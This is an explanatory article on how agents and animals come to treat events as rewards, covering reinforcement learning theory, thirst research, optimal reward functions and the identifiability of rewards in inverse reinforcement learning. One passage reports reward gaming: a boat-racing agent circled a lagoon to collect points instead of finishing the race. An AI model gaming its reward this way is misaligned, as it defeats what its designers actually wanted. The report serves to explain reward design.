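# What counts as a reward: how agents could learn reward concepts from primitive signals such as satiation and pain

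## The question: which changes in the world are rewards?

Reward is the signal that an animal or a machine uses to learn what to do by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies this kind of learning, a reward is a number, and training pushes the learner to collect as much reward as possible over time. Psychologists and neuroscientists also use the word for the food, water or money that an animal will work to get. In both senses, most events around a learner are not rewards, and computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about what determines which ones are.

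A thirsty rat presses a lever. A light comes on, a pump clicks, and sweet water reaches the rat's tongue. Tens of minutes later, its gut has absorbed enough of the water to rehydrate its blood. The rat will probably press the lever again, so it seems to have received a reward, but it is much harder to say which of these changes was the reward. It could be the sweet taste, the fading of thirst, or the rehydration of the blood. After some practice, even the light might be a candidate.

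These changes usually happen together, but experiments can separate them. In sham drinking, the water an animal swallows runs out through a surgical opening before the gut can absorb it. *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*, a review, reports that these animals drink far more than they have lost. Yet sham drinking also suppresses thirst for a while, according to *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* (Liu, Namkung and colleagues, 2026), which recorded from the neurons that promote thirst. Thirst can therefore fade without rehydration, so saying "the water was the reward" doesn't settle which of the two changes was the reward.

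Nothing in the environment comes with an evaluation, not even food or liquid. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* describes this point as often overlooked. If water is good for a thirsty rat and the click of a pump is neither good nor bad, something in the rat must make that distinction.

### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning theory has exact terms for what follows once rewards are distinguished from other changes. The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, which is information about the state of the environment, and chooses an action. Its *policy* is the rule that maps situations to actions or to probabilities of actions. After the action, the environment changes and the agent receives a reward, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. The *reward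 function* is the rule that assigns this number to each state, action or outcome.

By convention, anything an agent cannot change at will is part of its environment. The rat's environment therefore includes parts of its own body, such as its muscles, its tongue and the state of its blood. It also includes the machinery that computes the rat's rewards, even though this machinery is inside the rat's head. The reason for the convention is that an agent that could set its own rewards at will would have no task left to solve.

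An agent does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the *discounted return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts toward the return, and as γ approaches 1 later rewards count more. The *value* of a situation is the expected return from there if the agent follows its policy.

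Suppose that pressing the lever costs the rat some effort, worth −1, that water on the tongue is worth 10, and that everything else is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the three steps of the trial look like this:

| Where the rat is | What happens next | Reward for that step | Value of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the lever | It presses and the light comes on | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1 |
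| The light is on | The pump clicks | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| The pump has clicked | Water reaches the tongue | 10 | 10 |

Reward and value differ at every step but the last. The rat should press the lever even though pressing brings a negative reward, because the value of standing at the lever is 7.1. When the light is on, the next reward is zero, but the value of the situation is 9. Values are forecasts of reward, so without rewards there would be nothing to forecast.

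All of these figures depend on assigning a reward of 10 to the water, but the mathematics would work just as well if we assigned it to something else. If we assigned it to the light, pressing the lever would yield a return of 9, and the rat would then have no reason to drink. An observer who counted only lever presses could not tell the two reward functions apart.

If the reward of 10 comes from rehydration instead, half an hour later, and each further step lasts one second, then a γ of 0.9 shrinks its value at the time of the press to practically zero. The press still carries a penalty of 1, so the agent should not press the lever. With a γ of 0.9999, the delayed reward would keep about 84 per cent of its value, enough to justify the press, but animals seem to discount far more steeply than that. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reviews experiments on monkeys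 in which a reward lost about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its subjective value when it came after 4, 8 and 16 seconds, compared with the same reward after 2 seconds. A discount factor of 0.9 per second would produce surprisingly similar losses of 19, 47 and 77 per cent. A hyperbola fitted the monkeys' choices, and hyperbolas flatten out at long delays, so the value would not vanish as completely as it does in the formula. Even so, a hyperbola through those figures leaves a reward half an hour away with well under 1 per cent of its value. That is a long way to extrapolate from 16 seconds, but it suggests that rehydration by itself would do little to teach a rat to press a lever, and that the rat needs some signal that arrives sooner.

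Agents learn values from *reward prediction errors*. The error at a given step is the reward plus the discounted value of the situation the agent lands in, minus the value it had expected. The agent raises its estimate when the error is positive, lowers it when the error is negative, and leaves it unchanged when the error is zero.

### Innate and acquired rewards

Cognitive scientists who model decisions usually take the reward function for granted. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2025) asks where it comes from. He imagines someone in a kitchen whose reward function assigns 0 to the fridge and 10 to the chocolate bar inside it. The person opens the fridge only as a means of getting the chocolate, which is an end because it is rewarding in itself. Rigoli asks how outcomes become ends, and there are two possible answers for any given outcome.

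Some outcomes are *innate rewards*, meaning that evolution or an engineer has arranged for the agent to find them rewarding. Rigoli lists food, water and sexual partners as cases that scholars agree on for humans, and painful stimuli as innate punishments, or outcomes with a negative number. He also finds good evidence that social motives and curiosity are innate, because very young children seek out company and novelty even when they gain nothing else from them. No one knows how long the full list is, but Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, estimates that it has on the order of 100 items, each specified by different genes.

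Other outcomes are *acquired rewards*, which start at zero and gain a number of their own through learning. The light in the rat's cage may become one if the rat comes to work for the light itself. Psychologists would then call the light a conditioned reinforcer. To show this, an experimenter has to rule out the possibility that the rat still treats the light only as a means to water.

An agent detects innate rewards through *primitive signals*, which are hard-wired internal signals that mark an event as good or bad without prior learning. The standard examples are satiation, which marks food or drink as having met a need, and pain, which marks injury or the threat of it. Schultz (2015) notes in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* that pain has its own sensory receptors, whereas no receptor responds to reward as such. Satiation depends on signals from the mouth, the gut and the blood at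 different times, and Liu and colleagues argue that the quick relief of thirst after drinking is itself a learned prediction. How much of satiation is primitive is therefore an open question.

The value of an innate reward can also change. Rolls counts the taste of food as a primary reinforcer, his term for an unlearned reward or punisher, only when the animal is hungry. Whatever assigns the value therefore has to take into account both the taste and the state of the body.

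### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"What are the rat's rewards?" can mean three things: what makes something a reward for the rat, how a psychologist watching the rat could find out what its rewards are, or how the rat itself could find out. People discussing reward often confuse these questions, and an answer to one may be useless for the others. For example, a complete record of the rat's choices would greatly help the psychologist but not the rat's brain, which has to rate the first drop of water before any record exists.

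How an agent is built determines what counts as a reward for it. In a simple program, a line of code computes the reward. In a rat, the counterpart would be some circuit, together with the conditions that activate it. Describing that circuit and those conditions would answer the question, even if no rat or psychologist ever learned the answer.

A psychologist has to infer from the outside what an animal finds rewarding, and even recordings from the relevant neurons can mislead. Most midbrain dopamine neurons, between 75 and 80 per cent in the studies that Schultz reviewed in 2010, respond with a short burst to unexpected food or liquid. As the animal learns that a stimulus predicts the reward, the burst to the reward gradually fades and a burst to the stimulus replaces it. Someone who recorded only from animals already trained to expect water after a light would see activity at the light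 and very little at the water, and might well conclude that the light was the reward. These neurons carry something close to a prediction error, which depends on what the animal expected as much as on what it got.

An agent's own knowledge of what is rewarding can be patchy, as two examples in Pober (2025), *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, show. Marge finds the thought of frog legs revolting, eats some to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Homer, his mouth already watering, buys a chocolate bar that he adored as a child and finds it much too sweet. Pober disagrees with the philosophers Arpaly and Schroeder, who tie desire to what the brain treats as rewarding when it is received. He argues that their theory implies Marge wanted frog legs, or something that tastes like them, all along. Pober instead ties desire to the reward that the brain predicts, so Marge acquires her desire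 at the dinner and Homer really did want the chocolate.

Whatever one's view of desire, both people were wrong about what would reward them, and both found out by taking a bite. The bite could correct Marge only because something in her scored the taste independently of her opinion of it. Her discovery doesn't explain what makes frog legs a reward. An agent without access to such a score would have to work out its rewards from other evidence, which is much harder.

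### The behavioural definition and its limits

Neuroscientists have mostly used a definition that suits psychologists, which identifies rewards by their effects. Schultz explains that someone who studies vision can start from the physics of light and the receptors in the retina, but rewards reach an animal through all of its senses, and physics and chemistry can't identify what they have in common. Rewards produce learning, as when Pavlov's dog starts to salivate at a bell that precedes a sausage, or when Thorndike's cat keeps pressing a lever that once brought food. They also elicit approach and govern choice between options. Schultz adds that they evoke pleasure and desire, but concedes that nobody can measure these objectively in animals, so the definition relies mostly on learning, approach and choice. Rolls defines a reward more briefly as anything for which an animal will work.

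The definition works well as a research tool. An experimenter can use it to measure how much a monkey values juice by offering the monkey alternatives, and it covers money and works of art too. It also applies when an animal pursues a resource in one setting and avoids it in another, which a list of rewarding substances could not account for. The review *Neuroethology of reward and decision making* treats this variation as a reason to define rewards in relation to the species and its circumstances.

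Applied to the rat, though, the definition is circular. We explain why the rat presses more often by calling the water a reward, but we call the water a reward because the rat presses for it. This is harmless if we only want to measure how strong the rat's preference is, but the definition can't predict whether the rat will work for a liquid it has never tasted. It also wouldn't help an engineer build a thirsty robot, since "approach whatever you approach" can't be programmed. And if the rat has begun to work for the light, the light counts as a reward, just as the water does, whether it is an end for the rat or only a means.

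A defender could reply that many good definitions work this way. We call sugar soluble because it dissolves in water, and chemists found that description useful long before they could explain it. Schultz treats reward as a similar potential, so food remains a reward for an animal that is busy with something else. This seems right, but solubility can be explained in terms of molecules, and we would like a similar explanation for reward. Arpaly and Schroeder take a step toward one by defining a reward as whatever triggers reinforcement learning, a process inside the animal, but this doesn't explain why the water triggers it and the click of the pump does not.

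Schultz's evolutionary explanation is that food, drink and mates are rewards because animals that pursued them left more offspring. This surely explains why rats came to like water, but a rat at a lever cannot detect its reproductive success and must rely on something it can detect within its own lifetime. For its ancestors, wetness in the mouth, the end of thirst and the rehydration of the blood nearly always went together, so selection could have made any of them, or some mixture, rewarding. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) offers one definition that avoids the circularity, in which primary reward is an outcome's approximate ability to restore the body's internal balance.

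That is one of five answers with serious defenders. The other four are that a designer or evolution specifies the reward function in advance, that an observer recovers it from behaviour, that the agent infers it from unlabelled feedback, and that learned models predict reward while innate signals train them. Defenders of the five answers disagree on four main points: whether simple innate circuits can pick out concepts that a brain has to learn, whether an animal must learn what its hunger, thirst and pain are about, whether acquired rewards stay tied to the primitive rewards they came from, and what an artificial agent would learn from a primitive reward signal.

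## Reward as a signal specified by a designer or by evolution

In standard reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function before training starts. Because the reward function defines the problem, the agent doesn't have to work out which events are rewards, just as a chess player doesn't have to discover that checkmate wins. On this view, a rat doesn't have to work this out either, because its reward function was specified by evolution.

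A reward specified by a designer can work very well. According to Mathewson (2024) in *The Reward Problem*, AlphaGo mastered Go with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other step. A scoring rule outside the program decided who had won. AlphaGo still had to learn which positions were strong, but this meant learning their value, a forecast of the reward at the end of the game.

### Why the reward sits outside the agent

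The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018), is the source of the convention that an agent's environment includes whatever the agent cannot change at will, even its own reward machinery. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they apply the convention to robots too, counting their motors and sensors as part of the environment.

The rule concerns what an agent can control, regardless of what it knows. A Go program could store the complete scoring system and still have no way to change it. Mathewson points out that this arrangement lets researchers compare many agents against one standard, which they couldn't do if every agent used its own reward.

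Still, "environment" is an awkward word for something inside an animal's skull. In 2004, Barto, Singh and a colleague divided the environment into external and internal parts, and *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, builds on that division. The rat's external environment contains the lever, the pump and the water, while its internal environment contains the tongue, the gut and the blood, along with the *critic*, the component that issues the reward. The agent is only the part that learns and makes decisions. Even the rat's movements belong to the internal environment, since muscles turn the decisions into actions.

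In this view, all of an animal's reward signals come from inside the animal, though they depend on events outside it. In the technical sense, the reward is the signal that the critic issues when the water arrives, not the water itself. The sweet taste, the fading of thirst and the rehydration of the blood are all possible inputs to the critic. The learning algorithm uses only the signal's numerical value, so it works the same way whatever that value represents.

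### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which conditions goals must meet for this to be true.

They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Since outcomes are often uncertain, the preferences also have to cover gambles, which yield different histories with different probabilities. A reward function captures the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preferences do. Bowling and colleagues proved that a suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

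- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
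- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four are the usual axioms of rational preference, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in economics. They guarantee that a utility u can represent the preferences. We could then define the reward for each step as the rise in utility it brings, but computing that rise might require a perfect memory of everything that came before. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth axiom to remove this need. With it, the utility of a step t followed by a history h takes the form

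u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

and the reward r(t) depends on the step alone. This is the discounted return from the previous section, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to press two different levers in a row, in either order. Her ranking of left and right for the second press then reverses depending on which lever the robot pressed first. Multiplying by a positive γ cannot reverse a ranking, so no reward for single presses expresses her goal. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure, and the remedy is to include the previous press in the robot's state so that the reward can depend on it.

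The theorem should reassure a designer who knows what she wants, but it takes her preferences as given. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, Hadi (2026) describes a talk by Abel, one of the theorem's co-authors. A listener asked how the hypothesis relates to the question of where rewards come from. Abel answered that the two can be considered separately, and that the formal version turns the question into one about where preferences come from.

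Bowling and colleagues distinguish Sutton's hypothesis from a bolder one that David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton put forward in *Reward Is Enough* (2021). The bolder hypothesis is that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. The paper's example is a squirrel whose behaviour maximises one simple reward, such as satiation. To stay fed through the winter, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad and remember where it buried them, so a powerful enough learner would acquire perception and memory in pursuit of satiation. If the hypothesis is right, evolution could have kept the reward function very simple and left the rest to learning.

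### Searching for the best reward

Real animals seem to have longer reward functions than that. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach them. To explain why evolution would make exploration rewarding in itself, they treat the choice of a reward function as an optimisation problem:

1. Fix a learning agent, with all its limits, and a range of environments in which it might be born.
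2. Choose a fitness measure, which gives each complete life a score. In nature this would be reproductive success.
3. List the candidate reward functions that the agent could use, including one that simply pays out fitness as it accrues.
4. For each candidate, let the agent live out many lives in environments drawn from the range, learning from that reward alone, and average the fitness scores.
5. Call the candidate with the highest average the *optimal reward function*.

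In symbols, the optimal reward function is

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

where h is the history of a life in which the agent learned from r, F is fitness, and the average runs over environments and lives. The agent never sees F. It tries to maximise r, while the search, standing in for evolution, picks the r that yields the most F.

In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box held food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat in that step or the food escaped. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Each time the agent ate, its fitness rose by 1 and it was satiated for one step. It was hungry the rest of the time.

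Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and box positions. In one version there was food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. These were the winning functions:

| State of the agent | State of the boxes | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half only |
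|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated | Both open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Satiated | One open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A reward function that tracked fitness alone would assign one value to satiation and a lower one to hunger, regardless of the state of the boxes. The winning functions outperformed the best of these in both versions. Among hungry states, they give the highest reward to those with a half-open box, which makes opening boxes rewarding in itself. In the second version, the agent therefore spent the foodless half of its life playing with the boxes, and by the time food appeared it had learned where they were and how to open them.

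The winning reward also led the agent to run back and forth between the boxes. With the best fitness-based reward, it mostly waited at one box for it to close. The wait averaged ten steps and the trip averaged fewer, so running brought in more food. Agents trained on some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

The second experiment produced a much larger gap. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on it. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird learned a model of its world and planned with it, but the model was built on the assumption that the bird's current observation contained everything it needed to know. The candidate rewards combined a term for eating with a term for novelty, equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number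 of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. After it found a worm in one place, its model kept predicting food there, so it got stuck. The bird with the best reward had the same faulty model, but its reward for novelty led it to move on to the next corridor.

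The optimal reward can't do worse than fitness, because fitness is one of the candidate rewards. It does better when the learner is limited. In the boxes experiment, life was too short for the agent to find the best policy by learning from food alone, and in the foraging experiment the bird's model was wrong. According to Singh and colleagues, an agent with enough time, a stable environment and an adequate representation of it could reach the fittest policy with a simple fitness-based reward. Engineers often speed up slow learners with shaping rewards, which leave the optimal policy unchanged. These wouldn't have helped the bird, because the policy it computed as optimal was the one that got it stuck.

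These results count against satiation as the squirrel's only reward. Silver and his co-authors could fairly reply that their claim concerns powerful learners, and that a bird able to remember which corridors it had checked would have done well on satiation alone. But evolved animals are limited learners, and they seem to do better when some useful means are rewarded as well as the end.

Singh and colleagues chose what the candidate rewards could depend on, namely hunger, half-open boxes and the time since an action, and supplied a variable for each, so the search only had to find the numerical values. An evolving animal has no ready-made variable for "half-open box", so its nervous system has to detect half-open boxes before any reward can depend on them.

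### Does the world hand out rewards?

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objects to treating reward as something that arrives from the environment. In his view, the world only changes state, and the agent has to interpret the change as good or bad. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, an essay that takes up the argument from Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii, compares reward to colour. Photons exist outside the head, but the brain constructs colour from the signals it receives. The essay concludes that the agent must likewise infer reward.

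Much of this disagreement is about the word "agent". Goldberg uses it for the whole animal, while Sutton and Barto use it only for the part that learns and decides. Singh and colleagues put the critic inside the animal, which lets both sides agree that the pump delivers water and the rat's body turns the water into a reward.

The objection is stronger when the critic can't interpret an event on its own. A taste receptor can detect sweetness without any learning. But if company is rewarding, something has to recognise that another animal is present, and that may depend on what the brain has learned. The critic would then take its input from the learning agent, and the agent's learning could alter its own rewards. The agent still couldn't set its rewards at will, so Sutton and Barto's rule would still hold, but the agent would now have something to identify.

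### What a single number leaves out

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the reward hypothesis as one of three "dogmas", assumptions so familiar that researchers rarely examine them. Anyone who writes down a reward function accepts all five axioms, but Abel and colleagues doubt that every goal fits them. The completeness axiom requires ranking happiness against justice, or a walk on the beach against breakfast, and some philosophers deny that such things can always be compared. The independence axiom rules out some ordinary forms of caution about risk.

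According to Hadi, the neuroscientist Michael DeWeese defended reward in the discussion after Abel's talk. He argued that brains already have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for things as different as apples and walks on the beach. Apparent violations of the axioms might come from the shortcuts of a limited brain. This is a reasonable defence of reward as a model of how animals choose, but it doesn't explain how the brain sets the relative values of different things, which a reward function has to contain from the start.

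The other two dogmas are modelling environments in detail while leaving the agent vague, and treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution. The foraging experiment is evidence against both. The best reward depended on the defects of the bird's model, so nobody could have chosen it by studying the corridors alone. The bird also had to keep exploring throughout its life. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, ask how the reinforcement learning framework changes if building a usable state counts as a substantial part of intelligence. This matters for reward too, because a reward function has to be defined over states or observations.

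### Situations the designer never met

Learning lets an agent handle many situations that neither a designer nor evolution prepared it for. Rats did not evolve around levers, but a rat can learn to value a lever that leads to water. It is harder when the reward function itself must score something new. A short specification has to assign a reward to every event the agent meets, but it has been tested on only a few of them.

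Mathewson notes that even in Go, rule sets differ in rare cases about who has won, so AlphaGo's designers adopted a version that gives every finished game a computable score. They could choose the rules because people invented the game. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game with the player's score as its reward, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there. It crashed and caught fire, but scored more points than it could have by completing the course.

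Designers usually deal with such surprises by watching the agent and editing the reward. Mathewson recounts how Sony's team did this with its agent for the racing game Gran Turismo. When rewarded for progress around the track, the agent learned to stay close behind a fast opponent, so the team added a reward for overtaking. Evolution can make similar changes to a reward signal, but only over generations.

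Each edit also tends to reward a means. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how to achieve it, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix ends with means. The winning reward function in the boxes experiment also rewarded the agent for opening boxes, which helped because the boxes eventually held food. It would still have rewarded the agent for opening them if they had stayed empty for the agent's whole life.

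## Reward recovered from behaviour, and what behaviour cannot reveal

Singh and colleagues could print the reward function of the agent in the boxes experiment in a table, but nobody has such a table for a rat. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to reconstruct one from the rat's behaviour, by searching for a reward function that would make the rat's policy optimal.

The method assumes that an agent's behaviour reveals its rewards. Economists have long made a similar assumption, inferring what shoppers want from what they buy. In engineering, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could watch a controller work and recover the costs it minimises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000.

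An observer who only wanted to imitate the rat could copy its policy without knowing its rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use an argument by the economist Robert Lucas to explain why this is often not enough. People adapt their decisions to the rules they face, so a pattern of decisions under one set of rules may not hold under another, but their rewards should stay the same. Similarly, a psychologist who knows that a rat presses a lever for water can predict what it will do when the lever stops working.

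Theorists who study how much behaviour can reveal about reward usually assume that the observer knows the probability of every action in every situation and how the environment responds. A reward function is *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits these data. Any ambiguity that remains can't be due to a shortage of observations.

### Why one policy fits many rewards

A constant reward can explain any behaviour. If every outcome is worth the same to a rat, no policy is better than any other, so whatever the rat does is optimal.

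Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate this problem from two others. One is that a reward function has no natural units. They proved that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every possible environment. For example, giving four states rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is equivalent to giving them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents, and it seems harmless. The other is that the observed behaviour may fit two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in other environments.

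No experiment can rule out a constant reward, because an indifferent agent may do anything, including what an agent with preferences would do. A method guaranteed to recognise indifference would therefore misjudge some agents that do have preferences. Amin and Singh instead require a method to be right only about agents that are not indifferent.

### Moving the reward without changing the behaviour

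In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a systematic way to change a reward function while keeping its optimal policies. It starts by giving every state s a score Φ(s), its *potential*. If an action a takes the agent from s to s′, the new reward is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is *potential shaping*. Along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms contribute the following to the return:

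[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …
= −Φ(s₀)

Each step adds a term that the next step subtracts, so only the first score remains in the total. Since the agent can't change where it started, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

The rat at the lever shows how much shaping can rearrange rewards. Its original rewards were −1 for pressing and 10 for the water, with γ = 0.9. Suppose we give the lever a potential of 0, the light 9, the pump's click 10 and the end of the trial 0.

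| What the rat does | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses, and the light comes on | −1 | 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Waits, and the pump clicks | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Drinks the water | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Walks away from the water | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

The return from pressing and then drinking is 7.1 under both reward functions, but shaping has moved the positive reward from the water to the light. Simply moving the water's 10 points to the light would leave the rat no reason to drink, but with shaping it still drinks because it would lose 10 points by walking away. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* also uses shaping to explain the pleasure animals get from taste.

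### What the frequency of choices adds

An agent that always takes the best action shows which action is best but not by how much. Real animals vary their choices, and how often they choose each action can help show the size of the difference. Cao and colleagues therefore study an *entropy-regularised* agent, which receives a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how random the agent's choices are, and is highest when it takes all actions equally often. When λ is close to 0, the agent nearly always takes the best action, and as λ grows its choices become more even.

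The optimal policy of such an agent satisfies

λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, v(s) is the value of the state with future bonuses included, and E averages over the states that might come next. How often the agent takes an action thus depends on the immediate reward and on the value of what follows, added together. Rearranging the equation gives

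r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Cao and colleagues proved that, whatever values the function v assigns to the states, the formula yields a reward function for which π is optimal and v is correct. Every reward function compatible with π has this form. The observer knows π, λ and γ, but the behaviour does not determine v.

The ambiguity arises because an agent has more rewards than its policy has independent numbers. An agent with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 rewards, one for each action in each state. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 4 independent numbers per state, or 40 in all. The missing 10 are the values of the states. Cao and colleagues simulated an agent of this size, with γ = 0.95, and fitted rewards to its exact policy from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but they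 were not the agent's true rewards.

### Two rats with the same habits

We can check a smaller example by hand. A rat is either in its nest or at a water spout, and at each step it stays or moves to the other place. Its discount factor is 0.5. We choose λ so that when one action is worth 1 more than the other, the rat takes it three times as often.

| Where the rat is | What it does | How often | Reward A | Reward B |
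|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest | Stays | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Nest | Goes to the spout | 75% | 1 | −1 |
| Spout | Stays | 75% | 1 | 3 |
| Spout | Goes to the nest | 25% | 0 | 4 |

Under reward A, the rat earns 1 whenever it ends a step at the spout. Both places offer the same two options, so they have the same value, and ending a step at the spout is better only by the immediate reward of 1.

Under reward B, being at the spout is worth 4 more than being in the nest, or 2 more after one step of discounting. Going from the nest to the spout gives a reward of −1 but gains that 2, so it beats staying in the nest by 1. Staying at the spout gives 3 and leaving gives 4, but staying keeps the 2, so it beats leaving by 1. The frequencies are therefore the same as under reward A. Reward B is reward A after shaping, with a potential of −4 at the spout and 0 in the nest.

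Reward functions A and B predict different behaviour if an experimenter blocks the exit from the spout, so that a rat that tries to leave stays where it is. Both actions then lead to the same place, so only the immediate reward matters. A rat with reward A will try to leave on a quarter of the steps, and a rat with reward B on three quarters. This is a reply to anyone who thinks that conduct is all there is to reward, and that A and B are therefore two descriptions of the same rat. Watching the rat before the exit was blocked, for however long, could not have shown which reward function was right.

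### How a second setting helps

Changing the discount factor can also distinguish the two rats. At γ = 0 the rat ignores future rewards. With reward A it still goes from the nest to the spout 75 per cent of the time, but with reward B it goes only 25 per cent of the time, because it considers only the immediate penalty of 1. The shaping term contains γ, so a term that cancels out at one discount factor doesn't cancel out at another.

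Cao and colleagues turned this into a theorem about two agents that share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or their environments. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward that contains one unknown value per state, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. With S states and A actions, this gives S × A equations in 2S unknowns. If the two settings differ enough, an observer can use these equations to recover the reward function up to a constant. When they added a second policy with γ = 0.25 to their simulation, the procedure recovered the true rewards apart from a constant and a small numerical error.

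The original condition for "differ enough" was hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can test. The observer builds a matrix from the discount factors and transition probabilities. Its rank, the number of independent columns, must be 2S − 1, as it is for the rat with the nest and the spout. If only the discount factors differ, the condition is that the actions have sufficiently varied effects on where the agent goes next.

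A psychologist can change a rat's environment more easily than its discount factor. Amin and Singh studied an observer who chooses the environments and sees how an optimal agent behaves in each. If the observer can set any transition probabilities, a few environments are enough to recover the reward function except for its units. If only some environments are available, choosing the most informative one each time works nearly as well as the best possible plan.

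Rolland and colleagues proved that even this has a limit. If the state includes a feature that changes depending only on its own past and not on what the agent does, such as the weather, no number of agents or environments will identify the reward function. A rat might enjoy rain, but since it can't cause rain, its choices need not show this.

All of these results also require the reward function to stay the same from one setting to the next. That assumption is reasonable for a program but riskier for a rat, which may be thirstier in the second cage than in the first and may have come to like the light in the meantime.

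### When the observer misjudges the agent

To infer rewards from behaviour, an observer must assume something about how the agent chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines the three most common assumptions. The first is that the agent always chooses optimally. The second is *Boltzmann rationality*, where the agent chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. The third is that the agent is entropy-regularised, as described by Cao and colleagues.

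If either of the last two assumptions is correct, the observer can recover the reward up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keep the average the same. For example, if a lever delivers water half the time, a reward of 10 for water and 0 for no water leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 5 either way. Skalse and Abate conclude that this ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing else changes, because all the candidate rewards rank policies in the same order.

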